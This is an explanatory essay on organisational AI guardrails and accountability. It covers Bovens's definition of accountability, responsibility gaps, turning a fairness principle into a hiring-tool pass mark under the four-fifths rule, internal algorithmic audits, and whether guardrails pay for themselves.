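# Organisational guardrails for AI: ethics, trust and the accountability gap

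## What AI guardrails are and what accountability requires

An organisational guardrail is a rule, review, technical limit or oversight body that an organisation sets up to constrain how it builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI). Guardrails range from a sentence in a staff handbook to a committee that can halt a product. Companies adopt them to comply with the law, avoid embarrassment and reassure customers, and sometimes because people inside the company think a use of AI would be wrong.

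A written policy is the cheapest kind of guardrail. An insurer, for example, might forbid staff to paste customers' medical details into a public chatbot. In Computer Weekly's *Fundamental guardrails to address AI risk and value*, Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, also asks companies to write guidelines on reducing bias. She warns that multinationals find this hard because cultural norms and consumer law differ between countries.

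A review procedure is a check that a project must pass before it continues, such as a legal sign-off before recruiters start using software to rank applicants. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, propose that an ethics committee vet every high-risk system before release, and that organisations track what share of their systems the committee vetted.

A technical limit, or technical guardrail, is software that checks or blocks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. For example, a filter might stop a shop's chatbot from revealing another customer's address.

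An oversight body is a group of people with authority over the company's AI decisions. Sicular describes an AI council, generally under the chief information officer or the head of data, with members from across the business. In *AI ethics and governance*, Stackpole reports that Jeffrey Saviano, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, recommends placing formal responsibility for AI higher, with a committee of the board of directors.

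In practice, the kinds of guardrail depend on one another. A policy remains only a statement unless someone reviews it, and someone has to decide what the filter should block.

### From principles to guardrails

Companies wrote AI principles before they talked about guardrails. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found the Partnership on AI to develop shared good practice. In 2018 Google published a list of AI principles after its staff protested against a military contract. Governments, universities and professional bodies were writing their own lists, and a 2019 survey found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, note that nearly all of them supported transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Torkestani and Mansouri observe that the lists often didn't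 explain how anyone would carry them out.

The word "guardrails" suggested something more solid, and it spread quickly after ChatGPT introduced the public to language models. Coglianese and Crum (2025) collect examples in *Leashes, not guardrails*. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, called for government-imposed guardrails. A year later the consultancy McKinsey used the word for systems that keep a company's AI tools in line with the company's own standards, policies and values. So the word came to cover both a law that binds a company and a filter that the company can switch off. When the public asks for legal guardrails, a company can truthfully reply that it already has guardrails, meaning its own internal systems.

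Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, object to the guardrail metaphor. A guardrail works on a mountain road because engineers know where the road runs and because the rail keeps working without anyone attending to it. They think neither condition holds for AI. One language model may draft letters, write code and summarise research, and no regulator can map all its uses in advance. Its behaviour also changes as developers retrain it. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. If a regulator forbids developers to use racial variables, a model may still learn to discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban may make the problem harder for developers to find.

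Coglianese and Crum prefer the metaphor of a leash to that of a guardrail. They call the legal version management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to identify its own risks, write a plan for them, act on it, check the results and revise. Regulators have used this approach for food safety and toxic pollution, and Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less foodborne illness and less toxic air pollution after such laws took effect. They object more to rigid regulation than to companies' internal measures, and they expect that firms on a leash would install some guardrails of their own. But they add a condition that bears on every kind of guardrail, which is that someone must keep overseeing the firm. Without continuing oversight by a regulator, they warn, firms tend to produce the required plans as a formality.

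### What defenders and critics claim

Those who recommend guardrails to companies present them as good for business. Sicular argues that good governance "actually enables better innovation", though this sounds like a paradox, because staff who know the limits have room to experiment within them. Saviano describes executives in a frenzy to launch, and thinks firms that leave ethics until later risk lawsuits, losses and damaged reputations. Instead of simply approving or rejecting a new system, he recommends going ahead "with effective guardrails", monitoring the system continuously and adapting it as risks change. Their combined claim is that a company with good guardrails can deploy AI quickly and still be ethical, trusted and profitable.

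Critics of self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry writes and enforces for itself, object to who sets the limits. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as preferring that "the current companies define reasonable boundaries", and responds that digital platforms have asked for the same freedom for twenty years. It lists lost privacy, concentrated markets and the spread of misinformation among the results, and expects the pursuit of profit to outpace any meaningful guardrail. Whoever imposes a limit on itself can also lift it. A company that adopts a launch review in January, for example, can waive it in June without anyone's permission. For similar reasons, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends separating the ownership of AI systems from the management of their risks, so that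 independent bodies with the right expertise can take part.

Both camps say they want accountability, but they often mean different things by it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call the organisation to account. A company that describes itself as accountable usually means the virtue, while its critics are asking about the mechanism.

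### What it takes to be accountable

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed his definition of accountability while studying the European Union, whose institutions had a reputation for answering to no one in particular. He complained that in ordinary political speech the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) sets out his replacement, which is narrow enough to test. It requires an actor and a forum entitled to an answer, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

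Scholars have disagreed about that last element, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. In his view, the sanction doesn't have to be used or be a formal penalty. A fine counts, and so does a ruined career. In many countries, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still gets people redress.

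The definition excludes much of what companies call accountability, such as publishing information. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability because a forum needs facts, but publishing a document on a website does not oblige its author to answer questions about it. A public list of AI principles falls outside the definition for the same reason.

However, internal guardrails can provide real accountability under this definition, which depends on who owes an answer to whom. A superior can be a forum, and an actor can voluntarily take on the duty to answer, as when an organisation commissions an audit of itself.

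### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to decide on small loans, and that it turns down a woman who earns a steady income from four short contracts. The application form has room for one employer. A loan officer could have read a letter from her accountant; the software has nowhere to put it. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, the American Philosophical Association, identifies this as a general limit of automated decisions: facts of a kind that the system cannot take in cannot affect the outcome. (It adds that vendors often sell such systems as free of human prejudice when the systems have learned from biased human decisions.)

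If the bank has every kind of guardrail, it has a fairness policy, a review before launch, a rule in the software that sends borderline cases to a person, and an AI risk committee. At best, the woman's complaint reaches the committee, and the head of lending must explain to it why nobody tested the system on people with several employers. The committee asks for the test records, finds that he launched the system too early, orders a correction and cuts his bonus. All of Bovens's elements are present, with the head of lending as the actor, the committee as the forum, and painful consequences for him.

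The bank itself can also be treated as the actor, with obligations to the woman. The committee is part of the bank, so senior management can tell it to drop the matter, and its findings need not be shared outside the bank. The woman may ask for an explanation, but the bank decides whether to give one and how much to include. She cannot question the head of lending or see the test records. The bank judges its own conduct and decides what penalty, if any, is fair.

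An internal guardrail can give the applicant a named person, a record, an explanation, and even an apology and a loan. But it takes external accountability, meaning accountability to a body the organisation does not control, to provide a duty to the applicant that the bank cannot cancel, a judge it does not employ and a consequence it cannot avoid. European data protection law provides some of it. As Mumtaz and colleagues summarise the General Data Protection Regulation, it protects people from fully automated decisions with serious effects, requires safeguards that include human oversight, an explanation and a way to contest the result, and exposes violators to fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

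Internal work still matters to outside reviewers, because a regulator can learn little about how a bank tested its AI if the bank kept no records of the tests.

### The inner and the outer gap

An accountability gap exists where an AI system causes harm and no one has to answer for it. The loan case shows that there can be an inner gap, where nobody in the firm is responsible for the outcome, and an outer gap, where nobody outside the firm can demand an answer.

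A firm can have either without the other. Saviano describes a large bank whose developers, while still testing a system, find a systematic bias against 5% of its target customers. Management cannot solve the problem and takes it to the board, which cannot agree on what to do, so the bias stays. Although staff reported the problem openly, no one person was responsible for resolving it, which is an inner gap. In the reverse case, one executive at a well-run lender answers to the chief executive for every wrongful refusal, while the people refused get a form letter.

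Mumtaz and colleagues analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The organisations' own monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had exposed the rest. In 91.5% of cases, the analysis found no evidence of an accountability structure. A failure that a company catches and quietly repairs may never enter the database, so firms must detect more than 5% of their failures, perhaps far more. The 91.5% figure is probably too high, because the analysis relied largely on automated keyword searches of public reports, which will miss a committee that nobody wrote about. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how many firms have an inner gap. They do suggest that when a failure becomes public, an outsider has usually found it, so it matters whether outsiders can also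 act on what they find.

### Why AI makes the gaps wider

Large organisations have always tended to lose track of who decided what. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making this worse, and named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning affects each barrier.

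"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that no single one is plainly to blame for what it does. Bovens describes the same problem in government, where conduct emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Machine learning adds more contributors. The refused loan may involve a firm that sold the credit data, a technology company that trained the original model, a vendor that adapted it, analysts at the bank who chose the cut-off score, and a manager who approved the launch, and each can blame the next. Cooper and colleagues still insist that tracing a harm back along this chain is a technical problem that people can solve.

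Bugs are a barrier to accountability because programmers long ago persuaded the public that software errors are inevitable. That excuse was easier to dismiss in 1996 than it is now, because a statistical model will make some mistakes even when everyone has done their job. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting tumours that is right 94% of the time. Its developers can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected 6%. If someone rejects that explanation, the developers can call the miss a bug, and if someone rejects that too, they can go back to the statistics. Both explanations obscure the fact that people chose to accept a 6% error rate.

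Blaming the computer goes a step further and treats the machine as the culprit. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part but intends nothing. Stackpole recounts how a major airline tried this argument in court after its chatbot misinformed a customer about its bereavement policy. The airline claimed that the AI was a separate actor, but the court disagreed and held the airline liable.

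Ownership without liability means claiming every right over a piece of software while disclaiming, usually in the terms of service, any responsibility for what it does. It mainly affects the outer gap. Cooper and colleagues describe suppliers that cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine their systems, which prevents a forum from starting to question them. They also describe makers of robots and self-driving cars who shift the blame to the user.

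All of this assumes that somebody is at fault, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is. He reasons that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary machines, we can tell who is responsible. If a man uses a candle properly and burns his house down, the fault is his, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because candles aren't expected to explode. We can't divide responsibility this way when a machine keeps learning while it works, because it changes its own rules in response to what it encounters, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict the result.

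In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this. In another, a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist raises false alarms, because its designers rightly preferred those to missed cancers. No expert can check each result, because the program was built for places that lack one. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

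The AI Futures blog post *AI and Moral Responsibility* replies that when lifts stopped having human operators, no one claimed that this created a responsibility gap. Liability passed to the manufacturer for a faulty design, to the building's owner for poor maintenance, or to the passenger for misuse. This rebuttal is incomplete, because those lifts followed fixed instructions and Matthias is worried about lifts that learn. Still, the example is relevant to a footnote in which Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warning of its dangers, though he sets this aside as a different matter.

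Under Bovens's definition, accountability depends on who has to explain and to whom, rather than on who controlled the machine when it went wrong, and the actor can be an entire organisation. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may hold someone accountable because of their position, their ability to explain or their ability to pay, without showing that they personally caused the harm. The bank may be unable to predict what its model will do with a given applicant, but it chose to use the model, set the cut-off and decided how many refusals a person would look at. If it trains the model and then freezes it, it can also test the version its customers will meet, which removes much of the unpredictability in Matthias's argument, even if the model's inner workings stay obscure.

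So a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes need not leave an accountability gap, as long as someone has the power to name who must answer. Management has that power inside the bank, but someone else must have it over the bank itself. Matthias's emphasis has moved in this direction. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that nobody will close the gap without confronting the largest technology firms, including Google and Apple, and wealthy people whom no rule can constrain.

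## How a company turns an ethical principle into a working control

Suppose an employer wants software to choose which graduate scheme applicants to interview. Its published AI principles include fairness, but engineers can't program fairness until people at the company decide how risky this use is, what to measure and what result is good enough. Then someone has to review the tool, limit what it can do, monitor it in use, deal with problems and be accountable for the outcome. A bad early decision usually goes uncorrected, because the later steps only enforce what was already decided.

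### From a word to a pass mark

A company bases its ethical principle on its own values, the law and what it thinks the public expects. The principle is usually so vague that everyone can agree with it while interpreting it differently. For example, the head of recruitment may take "our AI systems treat people fairly" to mean that a hiring tool ignores an applicant's sex, while an engineer takes it to mean that the tool is equally accurate for men and women. They may both approve the principle and not discover that they disagree until a year later.

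Next, someone reads a description of what the tool does and to whom, and assigns the use a risk category that determines how much scrutiny it will get. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrows a model for this from medical devices, where regulators require little control over the design of a tongue depressor and a great deal over that of a brain implant. The risk depends on the intended use, so the same algorithm may be harmless for spotting cats and dangerous for spotting tumours. Classification fails when the description doesn't match what people do with the tool. If the recruitment team registers its software as an aid for sorting CVs, it may get a light review, even though recruiters never open a CV that the software ranked low.

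The company must then turn the principle and the risk category into a measurable requirement that specifies a quantity, the groups to compare and the data to test on. Our employer decides to compare the share of men the tool selects with the share of women. The common mistake at this step is to measure whatever the data already contain. An employer that records sex but not disability will test for sex bias, and may mistake that for a full test of fairness.

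The threshold turns the measurement into a pass or a fail. The employer requires the lower selection rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one, and tests the tool on old applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool selects 300 of the men, or 30%, and 200 of the women, or 20%. Dividing 20 by 30 gives 0.67, so the tool fails. It would have needed to select at least 240 women to pass. The simplest way for a threshold to fail is for the team to choose it after seeing the result, because the team could then choose 0.65 and pass this tool.

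The team has to find out why the gap exists. Perhaps the tool marks applicants down for breaks in employment, which are more common among the women and are a poor guide to how well someone will do the job. Adding 50 women because of their sex would not repair the tool, and it would invite a discrimination claim from the men.

### The judgements behind 0.8

A ratio of 0.83 depends on several choices that another careful person could have made differently. One is to count selections rather than rejections. The original tool rejected 70% of men and 80% of women. Dividing 70 by 80 gives 0.875, which makes the outcome look much milder than the 0.67 obtained by counting selections.

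The employer also chose to compare all applicants rather than only the qualified ones. Suppose that 600 of the men and 400 of the women are qualified, and that the tool selects only qualified people. The version that failed selected 300 of the qualified men and 200 of the qualified women, which is half of each group, so by this measure it was even. The version that passed selects 50% of qualified men and 62.5% of qualified women, which creates a gap in the other direction. Which version is fairer depends partly on why fewer women count as qualified. If the employer defines "qualified" using old performance ratings, and managers used to underrate women, the equal rates in the failed version reflect that prejudice.

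Raji and colleagues note that a company that would rather interview some weak candidates than miss strong ones will tune its hiring tool differently from a company with the opposite preference. They call the choice between these errors "a question about values", and testing cannot answer it.

The result also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose the 1,000 women include 500 white women and 500 Black women, and the 250 selected are 170 white women and 80 Black women. Women as a whole still pass, with a ratio of 0.83. But the selection rate for Black women is 16%, just over half the men's rate, and a test that compares only men with women will not show this. When groups are small, a single selection can change the result. With ten men and ten women, selecting three men and two women also gives a ratio of 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

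Finally, the 0.8 threshold is a choice. A stricter employer could require 0.9, and the tool that selected 250 women would fail again. The employer in our example took 0.8 from American employment regulation, where it has just lost much of its official support.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The 80% threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treated a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is a disproportionate effect on a group, whether or not it is intended. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, later issued guidance, *Select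 Issues*, on assessing adverse impact in hiring software.

In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines' approach conflicted with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The government's personnel office dropped the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The agency's agenda had projected that this would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC had said that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department has a separate copy, which was still in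 the eCFR in June 2026 as *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

Employers remain liable under Title VII for practices with a disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of disproportionate effect. A company may keep 0.8 as its own pass mark, but meeting it doesn't guarantee legal protection, and a rejected applicant can still sue. New York City also has a law on auditing hiring tools. On the day of that vote, the EEOC also ended the yearly reports in which large companies broke down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) says these reports were often among the first things the agency's investigators looked at. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies misused such data to favour some groups, and that investigators can still subpoena it. With less data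 routinely reaching the EEOC, more will depend on whether employers test their own tools.

### From a passed test to a supervised tool

Before launch, the employer reviews the test result, the risk category and a description of the tool. The reviewers should sign a decision to approve the tool, approve it on conditions or refuse it. Reviews often come too late to matter, after the company has paid the vendor and told recruiters the launch date. Reviewers may then confirm that a fairness test exists without asking whether it was the right test. The review's effect also depends on whether the reviewers have the power to block a launch.

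If the reviewers set conditions, engineers turn some of them into technical limits. In a hiring example from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, a person must review every adverse decision, and candidates must be told that the employer uses AI, see the key factors in the decision and have a way to ask for reconsideration. To enforce the human review, software can block each rejection until a recruiter has opened the file, but it can't make the recruiter read it. A recruiter with 1,500 rejections to confirm by Friday will probably click through them without reading the files, and the log will still count each one as a human review.

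Monitoring starts once real applicants arrive. Every month, the employer recalculates the ratio from the tool's live decisions, and the result either reassures the employer or triggers an alert. The ratio may drift from its test value because the applicants have changed, perhaps after the employer began recruiting at different universities. Monitoring fails altogether if nobody collects the applicants' sex or ethnicity. Even with that data, the employer learns how well the people it hired perform but almost never how well the people it rejected would have done, and this gap is hard to close.

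Escalation rules specify who must be told about a monitoring result, how soon, and what happens in the meantime. If the ratio falls to 0.7 in March, for instance, the head of recruitment might have five working days to explain it before the tool is suspended. Without a deadline and a default action, staff can ignore the alert or debate whether one bad month matters while the tool keeps rejecting people.

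All this requires a named owner who receives the alerts, can pay for repairs and has to explain the results. Stanford HAI describes a similar arrangement for a platform's recommendation system, in which the company designates an accountable owner, defines thresholds for harm, documents who can approve releases and keeps procedures for investigating incidents and compensating users. A company can easily get this wrong by naming someone junior who has no budget and can't suspend the tool, or by failing to replace a senior owner who leaves. Although the owner comes last in the chain, it makes sense to appoint one at the start, since somebody also has to answer for the choice of 0.8.

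### Auditing the chain from inside

A company can also examine the whole chain at once. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose an internal algorithmic audit, in which a dedicated team of employees checks a system against the company's declared principles before launch. They describe the process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider this a virtue in an industry that tends to move fast. The audit has five stages, each of which produces documents.

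The audit begins with scoping. The product team supplies its plans and confirms which principles apply, and the auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. For the hiring tool, they would ask who might miss out on a job interview and whether similar tools have gone wrong elsewhere. In the mapping stage, they list everyone involved, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a product could fail. The interviews with engineers matter because each decision may have looked sensible to the person who made it. One engineer might have trained the tool on past hires because the records were tidy, without knowing that another team would use it to reject people.

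The auditors then use a checklist to collect the product team's documents. These include a datasheet, which records where the training data came from, and a model card, which records what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors may write it or require the team to do so. In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's sex. They rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles. They agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks, gather the documents into a design history and write a summary report. The company may decide to abandon the system.

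Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented consultancy and two invented clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors realise that this seemingly trivial feature will exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different ideas about smiling. The consultancy can fix this with better data and a design that lets customers choose whether to use the feature. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm separates a family and a missed case leaves a child in danger, and the audit may end in cancellation. These cases make the procedure clear, but because the projects are invented, they provide no evidence of how often an audit would prevent harm or how often management would accept its findings.

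Internal auditors have a large advantage over outsiders because they can examine training data and unfinished models that companies usually protect as trade secrets. But Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and that audits can turn into reputation management. They note that in aviation and medicine, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. They also leave open how close to equal a system's performance must be. Their auditors could establish that the hiring tool scores 0.67 and that nobody had justified the 0.8 threshold, but they would have no method for deciding whether that threshold was right.

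### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Some critics see that missing method as the central problem. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, notes that many lists of AI principles resemble the principles of medical ethics, which doctors have used for decades with some success. But Mittelstadt thinks the medical principles work because of conditions in medicine that AI development lacks.

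Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. An employer that wants a cheap shortlist has no such common aim with an applicant who wants a job, and the company that builds the hiring tool owes its main duty to shareholders. Over its long history, the medical profession has also worked out in detail what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of a good developer. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for turning principles into decisions about individual patients, whereas most methods for building values into software have been tested in universities. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but software engineers usually don't need a licence.

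Mittelstadt's more basic argument is that nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle such as fairness alone. He calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that reasonable people hold conflicting ideas of it because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. Turning it into a requirement takes further judgements about the technology, the setting and the people affected, and each step needs its own justification. Even if every employee in our company supports fairness, that gives the company no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.9, or selection rates to error rates. He worries that public agreement on principles conceals these disputes and leaves developers to settle them alone.

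He also cites evidence on whether written codes change behaviour. One study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on professional conduct found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Most of this research concerns professions and companies in general, so it supports his conclusion about AI by analogy, but it still gives companies reason to doubt that publishing a list of principles is enough.

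Mittelstadt acknowledges that medicine's standards have not prevented all negligence, and that some of its most important rules followed atrocities, including Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study in the United States. AI development might form similar traditions in time, but he doubts this will happen soon because the field includes so many kinds of work and has no single public purpose. He recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, studying how real companies put principles into practice, documenting models and data, and commissioning independent ethical audits. He therefore supports procedures, but objects when companies claim credit for principles before doing the work.

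### What procedures, standards and in-house experts can add

One reply to Mittelstadt is that a company doesn't have to settle what fairness is to behave better. It can record which measure it chose, who chose it and what they rejected, so that someone can challenge the choice later. Raji and colleagues appeal to procedural justice, the idea that people have reason to accept an outcome if a fair and thorough process produced it. That seems right up to a point, because an applicant turned down under a measure that the company debated and recorded has a better basis for complaint than one turned down under a default setting. But the fairness of the process depends on who takes part, and companies rarely include applicants.

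ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI, is a more formal version of the same reply. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) explain in *Engaged AI Governance* that a certificate shows that an organisation has processes for governing AI, but does not specify what any particular product must do. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log. A certified employer will therefore have a process for setting fairness thresholds, or something similar, but an applicant can't learn from the certificate alone whether the hiring tool scored 0.67 or 0.83.

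Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied the "last mile" between company policy and the people who write the software. Researchers seldom get such access, but Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the company they studied. The company, a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, makes software to support training and work in industry, and it already held the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the AI Act, and in November 2025 eight colleagues spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them and ranking the resulting plans by impact and effort.

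Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The logging required by the Act would also help them trace errors that customers described badly, so they installed one system for both purposes. Other requirements needed almost no work. An audit confirmed, for example, that the product already told users when they were dealing with AI. But the developers saw little use in formal risk management or technical documentation, whose benefits beyond compliance they called "negligible". They were also unsure how to follow the data rules, since they used other companies' models and trained none themselves. The team placed all three requirements in the low-impact, high-effort part of the chart, labelled "Money Pit".

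In-house experts partly closed the gap between principle and practice. The company turned the ideas into a 12-month plan and added the tasks to the system its developers already used for their work. One participant had come to see governance "less like a necessary evil". Yet seven of the eight participants agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The company was small and willing, and its products fell outside the Act's high-risk categories. One of its own managers conducted the study, with an outside co-facilitator as a partial safeguard. The study reports better engagement and new controls, but it did not measure whether users were safer.

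The developers' ranking is the most useful finding for judging guardrails. They worked gladly on controls that helped users or themselves, and expected to treat the rest as box-ticking. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos point out that the unpopular requirements mainly serve auditors and regulators, who need evidence because companies are self-interested. Developers are therefore likely to be least enthusiastic about the records outsiders need to hold the company to account. At our employer, engineers might happily build a dashboard of monthly selection rates but put off writing down why they chose that measure.

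The team also did not have to settle a contested principle in the workshop, because it began with legal requirements, which are far more specific than "fairness". It still found some of them too vague to act on, which supports Mittelstadt's position. In response to his claim that proven methods are missing, the study offers one promising method, tried only once. It does not affect his argument about justification.

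### How many companies have working controls

Company policies on responsible AI have spread quickly. Stanford HAI reports that in a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share whose organisations had no such policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The share with no business function in charge of AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. In the same survey, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI, though this does not mean their organisations were certified to the standard.

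Working controls are less common than policies. The same survey scores companies' maturity from 1 to 4, where 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and 3 means it has all the necessary practices in place. The average in 2025 was 2.3, up from 2.0. When asked what held them back, 59% of respondents cited gaps in knowledge and training, 48% cited resources or budgets, and only 14% cited a lack of executive support.

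All these figures are self-reported, and the survey excluded China. Respondents have a reason to describe their companies favourably, and the 11% comes from an answer option in a question about the effects of responsible-AI policies, so it doesn't show what the other companies' policies contain. Published evidence gives a lower figure even for the first step, having principles. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large American companies, found that 37% of 110 companies disclosed AI principles. The two samples differ, and a company may have principles it doesn't publish, but outsiders can't hold it to those.

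The survey's answers about particular risks come closest to the hiring example. Inaccuracy worried the most respondents: 74% called it a relevant risk and 71% said their organisations were actively reducing it. For equity and fairness, the figures were 30% and 22%, the latter down from 29% a year earlier. Some of these companies may use AI only for tasks such as forecasting demand, where fairness between people hardly arises. Still, fairness appears on nearly every published list of AI principles, and little more than a fifth of the companies say they are working on it.

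## Whether guardrails speed up innovation and pay for themselves

More companies would test for fairness if doing so reliably made them money. Defenders of guardrails say that good controls both make money and help companies launch products faster. These claims are separate, because a review can delay a launch by a month and still pay for itself by preventing a ruinous lawsuit.

### How a guardrail could earn its cost

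In *AI4People*, a 2018 set of recommendations for European AI policy, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues argued that ethics gives an organisation a "dual advantage". It helps the organisation find uses of AI that people will welcome and avoid uses that people will reject even if they are legal. The two are connected, because a company that expects to catch its mistakes can attempt projects that a more nervous company would avoid. Floridi and colleagues added that ethics brings these benefits only where there is public trust and clear responsibility.

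The simplest way for guardrails to save money is to keep firms from building products they later have to withdraw. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, give the example of Amazon, which built a recruiting tool on biased data, found that it marked women down, and scrapped it. An early test could have saved Amazon some of the money it spent on the tool, though it would not have made the tool work.

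Guardrails might also speed up approval of low-risk uses. BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on responsible AI, recommends a quick review for these and a thorough one for systems that could do serious damage. Without such sorting, a tool that summarises meeting notes may wait three weeks behind a credit-scoring model. Sorting is faster than reviewing everything thoroughly but slower than reviewing nothing, at least until something goes wrong.

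Clear rules may also encourage staff to use AI. An employee who doesn't know whether she may put a contract into a chatbot will either avoid the chatbot or use it secretly. In Ohio State University's *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*, the law professor Dennis Hirsch says responsible AI management can "actually unleash innovation, rather than dampen it". He was discussing a survey of mostly very large firms, and expected less optimistic results from businesses generally.

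Companies with guardrails may also be better prepared for regulation. An employer that already records its tests will have less to do when the European Union's AI Act requires documentation. This advantage depends partly on predicting what the law will say, and American employers that built their hiring tests around the four-fifths rule were partly wrong, though their data and monitoring remain useful. Finally, a company with good controls might pay less for insurance, attract investors more easily, or sell more to customers who trust it.

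### When a guardrail pays the firm

A firm can compare these benefits with the costs. If we count only the harm avoided, a guardrail pays when:

cost < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm × share of the harm the firm bears

The cost of a guardrail includes any profit the firm loses through delay. The firm's share of the damage from a faulty AI system also matters, because much of that damage may fall on customers, job applicants or strangers.

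Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a guardrail costs $3 million and lowers the probability of a $100 million harm from 10% to 4%. This avoids $6 million of expected harm, so society gains $3 million after the cost of the guardrail. But if the firm bears only 30% of the harm, it saves $1.8 million and ends up $1.2 million worse off. The firm gains only if it bears more than half the harm, because half of the $6 million equals what it spends on the guardrail.

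Suppose $1 million of the guardrail's cost is for staff and testing, and the other $2 million is profit lost while the product waits for approval. Halving the delay without weakening the review would cut the total cost to $2 million, and the guardrail would then pay for itself at any firm that bears more than a third of the harm. Our firm bears only 30%, so it would still lose $200,000. Liability law could close that gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

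The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. If the risk without the guardrail is really 6%, the guardrail avoids only $2 million of expected harm but costs $3 million, so it is a waste for society too. Nobody can easily tell a 6% risk from a 10% risk before a product launches. The people estimating the risk often have an interest in the answer, and a team that wants to launch will tend to believe the lower figure.

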